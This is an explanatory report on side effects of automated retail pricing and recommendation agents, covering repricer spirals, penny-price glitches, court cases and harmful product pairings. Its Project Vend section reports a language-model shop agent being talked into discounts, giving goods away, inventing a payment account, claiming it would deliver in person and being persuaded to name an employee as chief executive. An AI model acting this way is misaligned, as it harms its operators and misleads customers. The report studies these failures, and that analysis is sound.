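# Side effects of pricing and recommendation agents in retail, and how to constrain them

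## Pricing and recommendation agents in retail, and what counts as a side effect

Shops and online marketplaces now rely largely on software to set prices and choose which products shoppers see. A pricing agent is software that sets or changes prices without a person deciding each one. It can be a fixed rule, a trained model or a language model. A recommendation agent chooses which products a shopper sees and in what order, or advises the shopper in conversation. Both use the shop's catalogue, which lists every product with its title, description, images, price and stock status.

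Shops automate mostly because they have so many products. A Walmart store carries over 120,000 of them and makes thousands of price updates a week, according to Walmart's *New tech better outcomes* (2024). The numbers are larger online, and *AIGP* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese company Alibaba that sets prices for about 200,000 products every day. Nobody can check that many prices by hand, so a mistake can reach customers before any employee sees it.

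### How software sets a price

Most pricing systems follow the same steps. The software collects data on what the product cost the shop, how much stock remains, what rivals charge, and how the product sold at earlier prices. From past sales it estimates demand, meaning how many units will sell at each price under consideration. It then picks and publishes the price that scores best on an objective, such as revenue or profit.

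The price an agent picks depends as much on its objective as on its data. For example, a lamp might cost a shop $6 and sell an estimated 100 units a week at $10 or 120 at $9. An agent that maximises revenue picks $9, because it brings in $1,080 a week instead of $1,000. An agent that maximises profit picks $10, because it earns $400 a week instead of $360.

The simplest pricing agents don't estimate demand. On a marketplace, several sellers often offer the same item, and the marketplace puts one of their offers behind its main purchase button. Sellers compete hard for this featured offer, which Amazon long called the Buy Box. Many use a repricer, a pricing agent that reacts to rivals' listed prices. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How Pricing Automation is Impacting E-Commerce*, Dana Popescu of the business school INSEAD explains the usual rules: stay some percentage below the closest competitor,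 always have the lowest price, ignore sellers with poor feedback. In her own modelling, such rules did about as well as more elaborate ones when their parameters were well estimated.

Larger retailers tend to use demand models. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) describes the system at Zalando, a fashion retailer in 25 European markets. Forecasting models predict demand and costs for each product at various discount levels, and an optimiser then chooses among the levels. *PepsiCo Deploys AI-Driven Pricing and Promotion Optimization at Scale* (2026) describes a similar tool at a manufacturer, which lets the user choose whether to pursue revenue, profit or a mix.

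Many of these models summarise demand in one number, the price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales that follows a one per cent change in price. It is normally negative, and ε here stands for its size. If demand follows the textbook form Q = A·p^(−ε) and the unit cost is c, then profit (p − c)·Q is highest at p = c·ε/(ε − 1). With a cost of $6, an estimate of ε = 3 gives a price of $9, while ε = 1.5 gives $18. At ε = 1 or below there is no best price, because every increase adds to the predicted profit. A moderate error in the estimate can therefore produce a very large error in the price.

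Reinforcement learning doesn't need a separate demand formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes it as learning values from sampled transitions, each a record of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. In a shop, the state might be stock and recent sales, the action a price change and the reward that day's profit. The method is attractive because it can count effects that arrive days later. Rawat also warns that these algorithms are sensitive to their settings and can settle on poor policies without any diagnostic sign. Experimenting on live customers is also costly, so Ma and colleagues trained the learning component of their system on six months of stored records.

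A language-model pricing agent reads text as well as numbers. The prompt in Alibaba's system contains sales history, clicks, earlier price changes, competitor statistics and business targets, as well as product descriptions and customer reviews. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives a discount. For a children's desk with good reviews, shortly before the school year, it set the price at 85% of list, while the older elasticity model set it at 71%. The types of pricing agent overlap here, because the engineers used a reinforcement-learning model to score candidate discounts and trained the language model on the better-scoring ones.

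### How software chooses what to show

*E2E-GRec* (2025) describes the three stages of a typical recommendation system. Candidate generation cuts a catalogue of possibly billions of items down to a shortlist. Ranking scores the shortlist with a more computationally intensive model, usually for predicted clicks or time spent. Re-ranking then adjusts the order for business aims such as diversity, fairness and advertising income. In large online shops, the final list often mixes ordinary products with paid placements. In *UGR* (2026), a new ranking system must leave the existing auction and pricing rules for those placements unchanged.

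Business rules can also be part of the objective. *Probe-then-Plan* (2026) describes a language model that plans product searches. Its training reward is the average predicted chance of purchase over the items retrieved, except that any item below a set relevance score counts as zero. Without that rule, the model could earn reward by answering a search for shoelaces with a popular phone charger.

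The ranking allocates exposure, which is how often shoppers see a product. Exposure produces clicks and sales, which become data for the next ranking. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which an agent's output changes the data that it or another agent uses for its next decision. Prices are also part of the loop. Ma and colleagues note that a price decision on one day affects a product's exposure and traffic over the following days, through search and recommendation.

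Conversational assistants can also make shopping more expensive without changing any price, by leaving out cheaper goods. Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, promised in September 2026 that the company's assistant, Sparky, would not raise a customer's price or hide cheaper options that meet their needs (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Walmart says it's not using personal information to set prices*, Associated Press).

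### Dynamic prices, personalised prices, tests and labels

Public debate conflates several practices. Modern Retail's *‘It’s not our approach’* (2026), for instance, uses "dynamic pricing" to mean both pricing by time of purchase and pricing by individual data.

Dynamic pricing here means changing a price over time in response to demand, stock, cost or rivals' prices, while charging every customer the same price at a given moment. There is no agreed definition. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority uses a narrower one in *dynamic pricing* (2025), counting only rapid and frequent changes in response to demand. It therefore excluded Ticketmaster's sale of Oasis concert tickets because the prices did not respond to demand, even though a second batch of standing tickets cost far more than the first.

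Personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, means using data about a customer to set that customer's price. In August 2026 the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, described it as using personal data to set prices according to what a company believes an individual will spend. Whether loyalty discounts and targeted coupons count is disputed. According to a 2026 law-firm overview on the legal site Mondaq, many businesses and legislators consider them a separate practice, especially where the customer has joined a scheme. Alibaba's system is dynamic but not personalised, because it excludes individual user profiles.

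A price test shows different prices to randomly chosen shoppers to measure how they respond, so two customers can pay different amounts even though nobody has used their data. Instacart, a grocery delivery company, described its own varying prices this way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Consumer apprehension grows as retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*. Electronic shelf labels only display prices, which a shop can change from a central computer. A shop can use them with any of these practices or with none.

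Dynamic pricing, personalised pricing and price tests can be hard for outsiders to tell apart. If two shoppers check the same product an hour apart and see different prices, any of the three could be the cause.

### What makes something a side effect

The term "side effect" comes from AI safety research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward doesn't account for the vase. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects", and an agent may then do great damage for a tiny gain on its task. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but a room contains many things like it, and nobody can list them all.

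A pricing agent that maximises profit is in the same position as the robot, because its objective contains no term for whether yesterday's customers feel cheated, whether a price looks like profiteering in an emergency, or whether customers still see a small supplier's product. In retail, a side effect is a change in prices, listings or the treatment of customers that the agent's objective did not specify and its owner did not want.

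This usage is broader than the original. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al.) reserves "negative side effects" for faults in the objective and treats failures from poor training data as a separate problem. In a shop the two often look identical, since a lamp on sale for one cent costs the owner the same whether the fault was in the objective or the cost file.

Whether an effect counts as a side effect depends partly on what the agent's owner wants. If a shop decides to charge some customers more and its agent does so, any harm is a result of the shop's policy rather than a side effect. Supracompetitive prices, meaning prices above the level that one-shot competition between the same sellers would produce, are harder to classify. Two sellers may each tell an agent to maximise profit and end up with high prices that neither planned but neither minds. Amodei and colleagues regard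 avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding harm to others, which is a reason to include these prices, since shoppers pay them.

### Four causes

The most obvious cause of side effects is bad input, which can be wrong data or a wrong estimate that the software makes from the data. For example, *Optimizing ARDL Models for Retail Sales Forecasting and Fair Pricing* (2026) fitted single-product models for apples, eggs, milk, bread and coffee, and every estimated price elasticity was positive, as if higher prices increased sales. Inflation probably explains this, because it pushes up both prices and sales and the figures were not adjusted for it. An optimiser set to maximise sales therefore chose the highest permitted price for each product, which for apples was a 25% increase. Only a ceiling tied to the consumer price index stopped it from raising prices further.

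An incomplete objective does harm even when the data are correct. Ma and colleagues describe how aggressive discounting raises short-term sales but erodes margins and limits the shop's later options. An agent with a short-term sales target meets that target by discounting this way. Similarly, a recommendation agent that ranks for clicks favours products that attract them, even if customers then return those products.

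Pricing rules that are reasonable on their own can produce absurd prices when agents interact. In 2011, two repricers on Amazon, each setting its price based on the other's, raised the price of a biology book above $3.5 million. Sellers who test a repricer alone will not find this kind of fault, because it appears only when another agent responds.

Manipulation is interaction in which a customer or seller deliberately exploits an agent. Popescu describes a seller who knows that a rival's repricer updates at six each morning. The seller keeps its own price high overnight, the repricer raises the rival's price in response, and the seller then slightly undercuts the rival while keeping a comfortable margin. The repricer has applied its rule correctly throughout. Customers can similarly try to talk a language-model agent into a discount.

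### Kinds of constraint

Retailers, marketplaces and legislators limit these agents in nine main ways:

- A price bound is a floor or ceiling that the price may not cross.
- A rate limit caps how far or how often a price may change in a given time.
- Projection replaces a forbidden price with the nearest permitted one before publication.
- A penalty lowers the agent's score for an unwanted change, so that the change has to earn its place.
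- An alarm alerts a person when a price or a sales figure looks abnormal.
- Human approval holds a price or listing back until someone accepts it.
- Rollback restores the last good price or listing after an error.
- A ranking rule requires or forbids certain products in what the shopper sees, whatever the predicted sales.
- A law makes the shop answerable for the result; New York, for example, requires a notice when an algorithm has set a price from a customer's personal data.

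The great advantage of a bound is that it works even when nobody knows the cause of the fault. In the grocery example, however, every product still went to the top of its permitted range, so the ceiling contained the error without correcting it. Penalties have a different problem, which is that they can discourage necessary changes. Amodei and colleagues consider penalising any departure from the starting state, but reject the simple version because such an agent would also resist changes that have nothing to do with it. Likewise, a pricing agent penalised for moving away from yesterday's price would be slow to respond when the supplier's price doubles.

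The amount of control an agent has also matters. Amodei and colleagues expect less harm from systems that only make recommendations to people than from those that act directly. In pricing, this is the difference between an agent that proposes a price to a manager and one that publishes the price itself.

### How common the systems are, and the evidence about them

Nobody has a good count of how many retailers use AI pricing tools. The Los Angeles Times article, from October 2026, cites a survey of more than 2,200 business leaders by the consultancy Simon-Kucher, in which 41% used AI software to gather market intelligence such as competitors' prices and a further 28% used it to optimise prices in real time. But the survey covered 39 industries, and the article calls the extent of use among retailers unclear. A January 2025 FTC staff report found that firms whose tools can tailor prices had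 at least 250 clients, including grocers and clothing shops, though buying such a tool doesn't mean that a client personalises prices.

Walmart reported that 2,300 of its US stores had digital shelf labels in March 2026. Formosa Deportiva's *Walmart is using light-up digital shelf labels*, a repost of a US news story, gives a later figure of more than 4,300. In that story, a Walmart executive says that prices change overnight and that people oversee the system. Asa Farquhar of Relex Solutions, which sells retail software, told the Los Angeles Times that changing prices throughout the day remains "exceedingly rare" in grocery and general merchandise. Frequent price changes are more common in online marketplaces.

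Evidence about side effects comes from several kinds of sources, and each has limits. Incident reports show that a failure happened but seldom how often such failures happen. Trials in which language models run a shop let researchers watch an agent's every step, though only in a very small business. Theory and simulation can isolate a cause in simplified markets, and recommendation experiments can do so with controlled choices of product. Researchers who collect prices from outside see real markets but usually have to guess which sellers use pricing software. Retailers' engineering reports describe how their own systems work, but the companies choose what to publish. Enforcement records can draw on internal documents that outsiders would not otherwise see, though many of the records contain allegations that no court has yet tested.

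## Incident reports: runaway prices and wrong listings

Pricing faults usually become public when a customer or seller notices an absurd price and writes about it. In the best-known case, from April 2011, two Amazon sellers were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book by Peter Lawrence, while used copies cost about $35.

### The book-price spiral

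The biologist Michael Eisen heard about the prices from a researcher in his laboratory who had tried to buy a copy. According to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011), which quotes Eisen's account, the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. Both prices were higher the next day, so Eisen kept checking, and they rose every day.

Eisen worked out the sellers' pricing rules by comparing their prices. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that profnath charged 99.83% of its rival bordeebook's price. Bordeebook charged 1.270589 times profnath's price, according to Eisen, whom Gizmodo quotes in *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon*.

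Each rule makes some sense by itself. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it would have needed a price that covered the purchase and left a profit.

Together, the rules could only push prices up. If profnath charges P, bordeebook moves to 1.270589 × P. Profnath then moves to 0.9983 times that, which is about 1.2684 × P. Each full cycle therefore raises both prices by about 27%, and after n cycles profnath charges

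P × 1.2684ⁿ.

A copy that starts at $100 costs $1,078 after ten cycles and about $11,600 after twenty. Its price passes $1 million on the 39th cycle, since a 10,000-fold increase takes ln(10,000) / ln(1.2684) ≈ 38.7 cycles. That is less than six weeks at one cycle a day, or less than 40 minutes at one cycle a minute.

The recorded prices fit this arithmetic closely. Ten cycles from the $2,198,177.95 that Eisen first saw give the peak price of $23,698,655.93, reached on 18 April, to within 0.001%, so both rules must have run unchanged between those two prices. If the starting price was around $100 and the pace was always one cycle a day, the spiral had already been running for about 41 days when Eisen found it, apparently without anyone at either company checking the price.

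The runaway pricing ended when someone stepped in. On 19 April, profnath cut its price to $106.23 and bordeebook followed at $134.97, again 1.27 times as much, according to AskWoody. A week later, Amazon listed only one new copy, from bordeebook, at $976.98.

A price ceiling for either seller would have stopped the spiral, because each price depended on the other. Suppose profnath's software had a $200 ceiling. Starting from $100, profnath's price would reach the ceiling on the third cycle and stay there. Bordeebook's price would then stop at 1.270589 × $200, or $254.12, even without its own ceiling. If bordeebook had the $200 ceiling instead, profnath's price would stop at $199.66.

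A rate limit is weaker here. If profnath could raise its price by at most 5% a day, the climb from $100 to $1 million would take 189 days instead of 39. An employee would have more time to catch the problem, but the price would still reach $1 million if nobody noticed. Marketplaces can also intervene, as Amazon does when it removes offers it considers too expensive.

When two sellers each set their price as a fixed multiple of the other's, prices spiral upwards without limit if the product of the multiples is above 1 and fall towards zero if it is below 1. This would be simple to check in advance if a seller knew both multiples, but it knows only its own. It can estimate the rival's from past prices, as Eisen did, but the rival can change its rule at any time.

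### Stock sold for a penny

The high book prices did little direct harm, since hardly anyone would pay $23 million for a book. A price that is far too low is more dangerous because customers start buying immediately.

Between 7pm and 8pm on Friday 12 December 2014, the repricing tool RepricerExpress cut British sellers' prices for some goods on Amazon's UK site to as little as 1p, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). The company behind the tool, based in Derry, Northern Ireland, had advertised it on its website as "risk free and safe in every way".

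The company had a fix in place by 8pm, according to ChannelX (2014), but some sellers had made many hundreds of sales by then. One shopper posted that she had bought an incense holder she didn't need. The video-game retailer Go2Games told Channel 4 News that it had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) reports losses of up to $30,000. In EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*, one merchant claims to have lost £100,000 of stock within two hours, although the fault reportedly lasted less than two hours. These are sellers' own figures, given within days of the event, and they may count stock at its retail price or include orders that sellers later cancelled.

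The cause is also less clear than in the book case. Fortune describes a self-reinforcing loop that repriced goods down to a penny, which would be the book spiral in reverse. But a loop of small price cuts would have had to run very fast. If two sellers each undercut the other by 1%, the price falls by about 2% a cycle and takes 459 cycles to drop from £100 to 1p. To finish within an hour, they would have to complete a cycle about every eight seconds. Either the cuts were much larger or a software fault set very low prices directly.

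A working price floor would have limited the loss under either explanation. If a seller pays £6 for an item and sets a floor of £7, the item cannot sell for a penny, whatever rivals charge. However, a floor enforced only by the repricer may fail when the repricer does. It is safer to have separate software check the price again just before publication.

Sellers can also lose money through a marketplace's own tools. In *Possible Pricing Error*, an undated thread on Amazon's seller forum, participants blame a button that matches their price to the featured offer. One believes the button was using shipping charges as prices, and reports selling hundreds of product lines at 50p to £1. The posts don't include Amazon's account, so they establish only that several sellers saw the same problem at about the same time.

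### Why buying software makes errors more expensive

A wrong price costs a shop more the longer it stays up and the faster customers order. Companies mostly try to shorten the time it stays up, for instance with automated alarms, but software that buys goods changes how fast orders come in.

People can respond quickly to a wrong price even without such software, as a case from Singapore shows. On 8 January 2003, a mistake at the online shop Digilandmall cut the price of a Hewlett-Packard laser printer from S$3,854 to S$66. The wrong price stayed online for almost five days. At 1.17am on 13 January, a man heard about it from a friend in an online chat. He told others by telephone and e-mail, including 54 friends and business associates in one message. He and five friends had ordered 1,606 printers by the time the shop discovered the error at about 9.15 that morning. Altogether, 784 people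 ordered 4,086 printers. Supplying them all at S$66 instead of the normal price would have cost the shop about S$15.5 million.

A buying bot can check thousands of product pages continuously and order as soon as a price drops below a set level. Suppose a shop has 500 coffee machines that cost it £80 each and lists them at £1 by mistake. If people order 20 an hour and an employee corrects the price after an hour, the shop loses £1,580. If bots order all 500 in the first minute, the shop loses £39,500, even if an employee corrects the price after five minutes.

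Shops therefore need constraints that act before an order is final. They can limit the quantity per customer, although a buyer with many accounts can get round this. They can also hold any order whose price is far below last week's until a person approves it. Payment checks sometimes have the same effect by accident. Klerk.ru (2026) reports that when the marketing company Merkle tested shopping programs, a bank blocked four payments as possible fraud and people had to release them by hand. In the same test, the price at payment twice differed from the price on the website.

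### Who pays when a shop refuses to honour the price

After the penny sales, The Conversation noted that shops usually respond to a wrong price by cancelling the orders and explaining the mistake, perhaps with a small gift. Amazon told RepricerExpress that it would not penalise the affected sellers. This helped with orders that had not yet shipped, but some parcels had already left. Whether a shop may cancel depends on the country, and courts in Singapore and Russia have reached very different results.

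An employee's mistake, not a pricing agent, caused the Digilandmall error. According to the Singapore High Court's judgment in *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2004), employees of a related company were learning to use "Price Mass Upload", a tool that changed prices on several websites at once. The training template contained a printer's real product number and made-up figures. One employee uploaded it to a live website instead of the test site, and the software immediately copied the figures to all three of the group's sites. The printer's description became "55" and its price "66". The judge noted that online errors can grow almost instantly and may be harder to detect than errors in a face-to-face sale.

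Six friends sued Digilandmall.com after it refused to deliver printers they had ordered for S$105,996, which had a market value of S$6,189,524. The friends lost in 2004 and again in the Singapore Court of Appeal in 2005 (*Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd*).

In Singapore, a shop is normally bound by its offer even if it made a mistake, and the parties agreed that the automated system had formed a contract with each successful order. But if the mistake concerns something fundamental, such as the price, and the buyer knows about it, the contract is void, which means that it never existed.

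The two courts disagreed about how much the buyer must know. The trial judge thought it enough that a reasonable person would have recognised the error. The appeal judges required actual knowledge, though they counted deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge. If the buyer merely ought to have known, a court may still cancel the contract, but only if the buyer also behaved improperly, for example by keeping quiet about a suspected mistake.

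The evidence against the friends was strong. In the chat, the first buyer's friend had suggested somebody had posted the wrong price, and the buyer hoped the shop hadn't realised yet. Others had looked up the printer and found that it normally sold for about US$2,000. One ordered 760 printers in the middle of the night. Digilandmall's own carelessness did not automatically prevent it from relying on the mistake.

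This rule protects shops mainly from absurd prices. If a faulty demand estimate leads an agent to price a S$100 lamp at S$80, buyers have no reason to suspect a mistake, and the shop must bear the loss. Yet moderate errors like this are probably the ones a pricing agent can repeat across thousands of products before anyone notices.

Russia's Supreme Court was harder on one retailer. A man from Volgograd ordered designer clothes from the Moscow department store TSUM for 19 to 129 roubles each. TSUM said that a technical fault had made the prices 846 times too low. Three courts agreed with the store, but in June 2023 the Supreme Court overturned their rulings and ordered a new hearing, as TASS's *Court favors Russian shopper who bought high-end items at rock-bottom prices* (2023) reports. According to Klerk.ru, the Supreme Court considered the cause and nature of the fault important, and nobody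 had proved either.

Klerk.ru describes two similar rulings. In December 2023 the Supreme Court rejected the electronics chain DNS's argument that its pricing program had failed. DNS had set the prices itself, the buyer had accepted them, and a lack of stock did not cancel the duty to deliver. In January 2024 the court sided with a customer who had ordered two desks for 7,242 roubles each. The seller had called the price an outdated technical error and returned the money, but the court held that a refund alone does not legally justify refusing to deliver.

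The Supreme Court also issued general guidance in October 2023. Pepeliaev Group's *Overview of court practice* (2023) explains that a seller cannot change the price once the order receives a number. Consumers are not expected to recognise a technical error, partly because shops hold so many sales. A shop can still ask a court to cancel a contract over an obvious slip or misprint, but it has to prove the fault. Business buyers have less protection, since their contract may allow the seller to cancel.

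The discount was far larger in the TSUM case than in Singapore, where Digilandmall's printer was about 58 times too cheap, yet TSUM did worse. The main difference was what each retailer had to prove. Digilandmall could reconstruct its error to the minute and show from the buyers' messages that they knew the price was a mistake. A retailer that lets software set prices should therefore log every change, including the data and rule behind it, or it may be unable to show that a fault happened.

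Klerk.ru argues that if a program places an order, Russian law treats the person whose account and card it used as the buyer, because a program is not a legal person and cannot be anyone's representative. The buyer has the usual rights against the shop but probably cannot recover the money from the bank by claiming that the payment was unauthorised.

### Listings that other shops did not ask for

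An agent can also get the product itself wrong. Amazon's Shop Direct displays goods from other companies' websites alongside Amazon's own. For some of these goods, Buy for Me lets customers order without leaving Amazon. An AI agent enters the customer's details on the other shop's website and places the order.

In December 2025 and January 2026, owners of small online shops complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking. Some received orders for goods that were out of stock or that they had never sold. In other cases, the product in the order did not match the one in the listing. Some owners who had their goods removed found that empty listings remained with the product's or shop's name.

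Copying a catalogue makes such errors likely. When a shop sells its last notebook, it updates its own website, but a copy elsewhere stays wrong until the next update. The copying software can also match the wrong picture or price to a product that comes in several sizes or colours. Customers may blame the small shop, although it did not write the listing and may not know that it exists.

Amazon told CNBC that it was testing the programmes to help customers find brands it didn't sell and to bring those brands new business. Shops could leave by sending an e-mail, and Amazon would remove them promptly. But shops have to find out for themselves that they have been included before they can ask to leave.

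Only part of this was a side effect. Amazon's policy was to list shops that had not agreed, but it presumably did not want orders for products that don't exist. Asking shops for permission first would address the policy. Preventing the wrong orders requires checking stock and product version on the shop's own website immediately before purchase. The empty listings suggest that removals should be checked too, since taking a product off sale doesn't necessarily delete its page.

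### Dangerous combinations

Recommendation agents can cause harm even when every listing is correct. In 2017 Channel 4 News reported that Amazon's automated suggestions grouped products that are legal to buy separately but can be combined to make explosives. Amazon said it would review its website.

Systems commonly produce "bought together" suggestions by comparing how often two products appear in the same order with how often they would by chance. Suppose a shop has a million orders, of which 100 contain product A, 100 contain product B and 20 contain both. By chance, only 0.01 orders would contain both, so the pair appears 2,000 times as often as expected. A system that ranks pairs by this ratio will recommend B to everyone who looks at A.

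The calculation works as well for two dangerous chemicals as for a tent and its pegs. Rare products with few uses can score especially high, because their buyers tend to want the same other things. Some customers then add the suggested product to their orders, which can strengthen the link further. Teachers or hobbyists could produce the same pattern, so a suggestion doesn't prove that anyone has used the products to do harm.

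Families of people who died by suicide after buying sodium nitrite have sued Amazon. The substance has ordinary uses, such as curing meat, but is poisonous in high concentrations. The families allege that Amazon kept selling it despite warnings and that its recommendations paired it with other products that could assist a suicide.

Early rulings largely favoured Amazon. A federal judge in Seattle dismissed one case in 2023, and in 2024 a Washington state appeals court ordered the dismissal of others that a trial judge had allowed to continue. The state's Supreme Court then took up the families' appeal. The early rulings addressed whether the families had a legal claim, not how the suggestions arose or whether any buyer had followed them.

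The most direct constraint is a ranking rule that excludes whole categories, such as concentrated chemicals, from automated suggestions. This is more practical than banning individual pairs of products, because a catalogue of one million products contains almost 500 billion possible pairs, too many to review. The shop loses a few harmless recommendations, and the rule depends on each product being in the right category.

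### How common are these faults?

Anyone can recalculate the book's price spiral from the published prices, so there is little doubt about the mechanism. But even many such reports can't establish an error rate without a count of the prices the software set correctly in the same period.

Even a very reliable system will produce some incidents at a large enough scale. Alibaba's system sets about 200,000 prices a day, or 73 million a year. If one in a million were badly wrong, there would be 73 bad prices a year. The handful of famous cases across all of online retail is therefore compatible with an extremely low error rate, but also with a much higher one, since most errors never become news. For example, a lamp priced 15% too high for a week would not be reported, and the shop might never find out.

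The same gap makes it hard to judge from incident reports how well constraints work. When a price floor blocks a one-penny price, no customer sees it and no newspaper reports it, so the public record consists almost entirely of cases where protections were missing or failed. Trials such as Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a language model ran a small shop, at least let researchers record both the decisions that went well and those that didn't.

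## Trials in which language models run a shop

In 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude language models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic ran the trial, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems. The customers were Anthropic employees paying real money. The researchers could read the agent's messages and notes, which incident reports almost never include.

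### Phase one: an agent that customers could talk down

The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to Anthropic, Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to reply to customers. It could search the web, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, the office's messaging service. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. It could e-mail Andon Labs' staff to ask them to restock the fridge, and e-mail wholesalers to order goods. Claudius didn't know that Andon Labs was also acting as the wholesalers.

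Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused orders for sensitive items, but it was bad at pricing. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, a small, very heavy block of metal, others wanted them too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. One large purchase of metal cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's net worth. Anthropic published a chart of the decline but did not state the total loss.

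Claudius also missed chances to charge more. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when Sumo Citrus oranges went from $2.50 to $2.95. It kept charging $3.00 for Coke Zero even after a customer pointed out that the employee fridge next to the shop had the same drink for free.

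Customers soon discovered that they could get discounts by asking. Claudius handed out numerous discount codes, let other customers use them to reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave away goods ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It also offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers, so the discount was in effect a general price cut. At 25% off, an item that cost the shop $8 and was listed at $10 would sell for $7.50, a loss of 50 cents.

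When an employee questioned the 25% discount, Claudius said the employee had made an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. Both repricers in the book-price spiral applied their rules exactly, but Claudius didn't consistently follow its instructions to run a profitable shop. An owner therefore can't rely on a sensible objective in the prompt to prevent below-cost prices.

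Some of the model's errors did not involve price levels, so a price bound would not catch them. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. On 1 April 2025 it claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

### Phase two: procedures helped more than a supervisor

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that the business was doing much better and that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. The agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

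Anthropic counts mandatory procedures among the most effective changes. Claudius now had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a customer's request for a new product. The prices and delivery times it quoted went up but were more realistic. Better tools also helped. The inventory system always showed what the shop had paid for each item, and Claudius could send payment links to collect money before it ordered anything. A customer database kept track of people and orders.

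Claudius still couldn't pay for anything itself, so a person had to approve each purchase. Requiring approval limits how much stock an agent can buy on a customer's whim, but not the price it later charges for that stock. The cost display and the research procedure address that price.

The biggest disappointment was a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. It set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week. It also ordered Claudius to get approval for all financial decisions and never to accept a margin below 50%. If the margin is a share of the selling price, an item that costs the shop $10 must sell for at least $20.

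Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, and the number of free items halved. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. It approved roughly 89% of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently and refused over a hundred.

The drop in discounts may therefore have saved very little. Suppose 100 discounts of $5 and 10 refunds of $20 cost a shop $700 in a month. If discounts fall by 80% and refunds triple, the resulting 20 discounts and 30 refunds also cost $700. Anthropic doesn't publish the amounts needed for this calculation in the real shop, but it thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of Cash.

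Cash, the supervising agent, ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. If an agent grants a bad discount on one request in ten, a supervisor that independently misses a tenth of them reduces the rate to one in a hundred, but a supervisor that makes the same mistakes as the agent leaves it at one in ten. Cash was also unreliable at arithmetic. In one message it calculated the gap between $2,649.20 in revenue and a $15,000 target as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

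A third agent, Clothius, did better. It designed and ordered custom clothing and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit, while Claudius concentrated on food and drinks. Anthropic attributes Clothius's better results partly to this clear division of work.

It's hard to say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and prompts over the same months. The customers changed too. Anthropic credits better prompts with reducing unwise discounts, but adds that employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

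Employees also tried other tricks. One engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. In a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for it, and then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir was the actual chief executive, and the researchers had to step in to prevent a customer from having the authority to approve his own discounts.

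Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test the agent, Claudius, in their newsroom. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, it started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering items that included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Claudius had become better at ordinary business, but people could still deliberately exploit it.

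### Bigger shops, few results

Andon Labs runs other businesses of this kind. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), it had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms by August 2025, and their sales totaled more than $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine.

Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a far more expensive trial. Luna, an agent that runs on a Claude model, manages a shop in San Francisco that sells snacks, candles and books. Andon Labs gave it $100,000, a credit card and two human employees. Rent is $7,500 a month, so without sales the budget would cover about 13 months' rent on a three-year lease. The founders say they want to find out where the agent fails, not to earn retail margins, so the trial is weak evidence of whether an agent can price for profit.

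Mona, another Andon Labs agent, has made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and lost money on one event for publicity, according to Distill Intelligence, a site that tracks company news. The sales figure doesn't include Mona's costs, so it doesn't show whether the business is profitable.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent and run their own online businesses in the real world. Eight of the listed businesses, including one for funeral programmes and one called Santa Picked Up, had made 11 sales between them. All eight were losing money, with combined losses of $1,142. Models earn much more in the same company's simulations.

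### A simulated year with a vending machine

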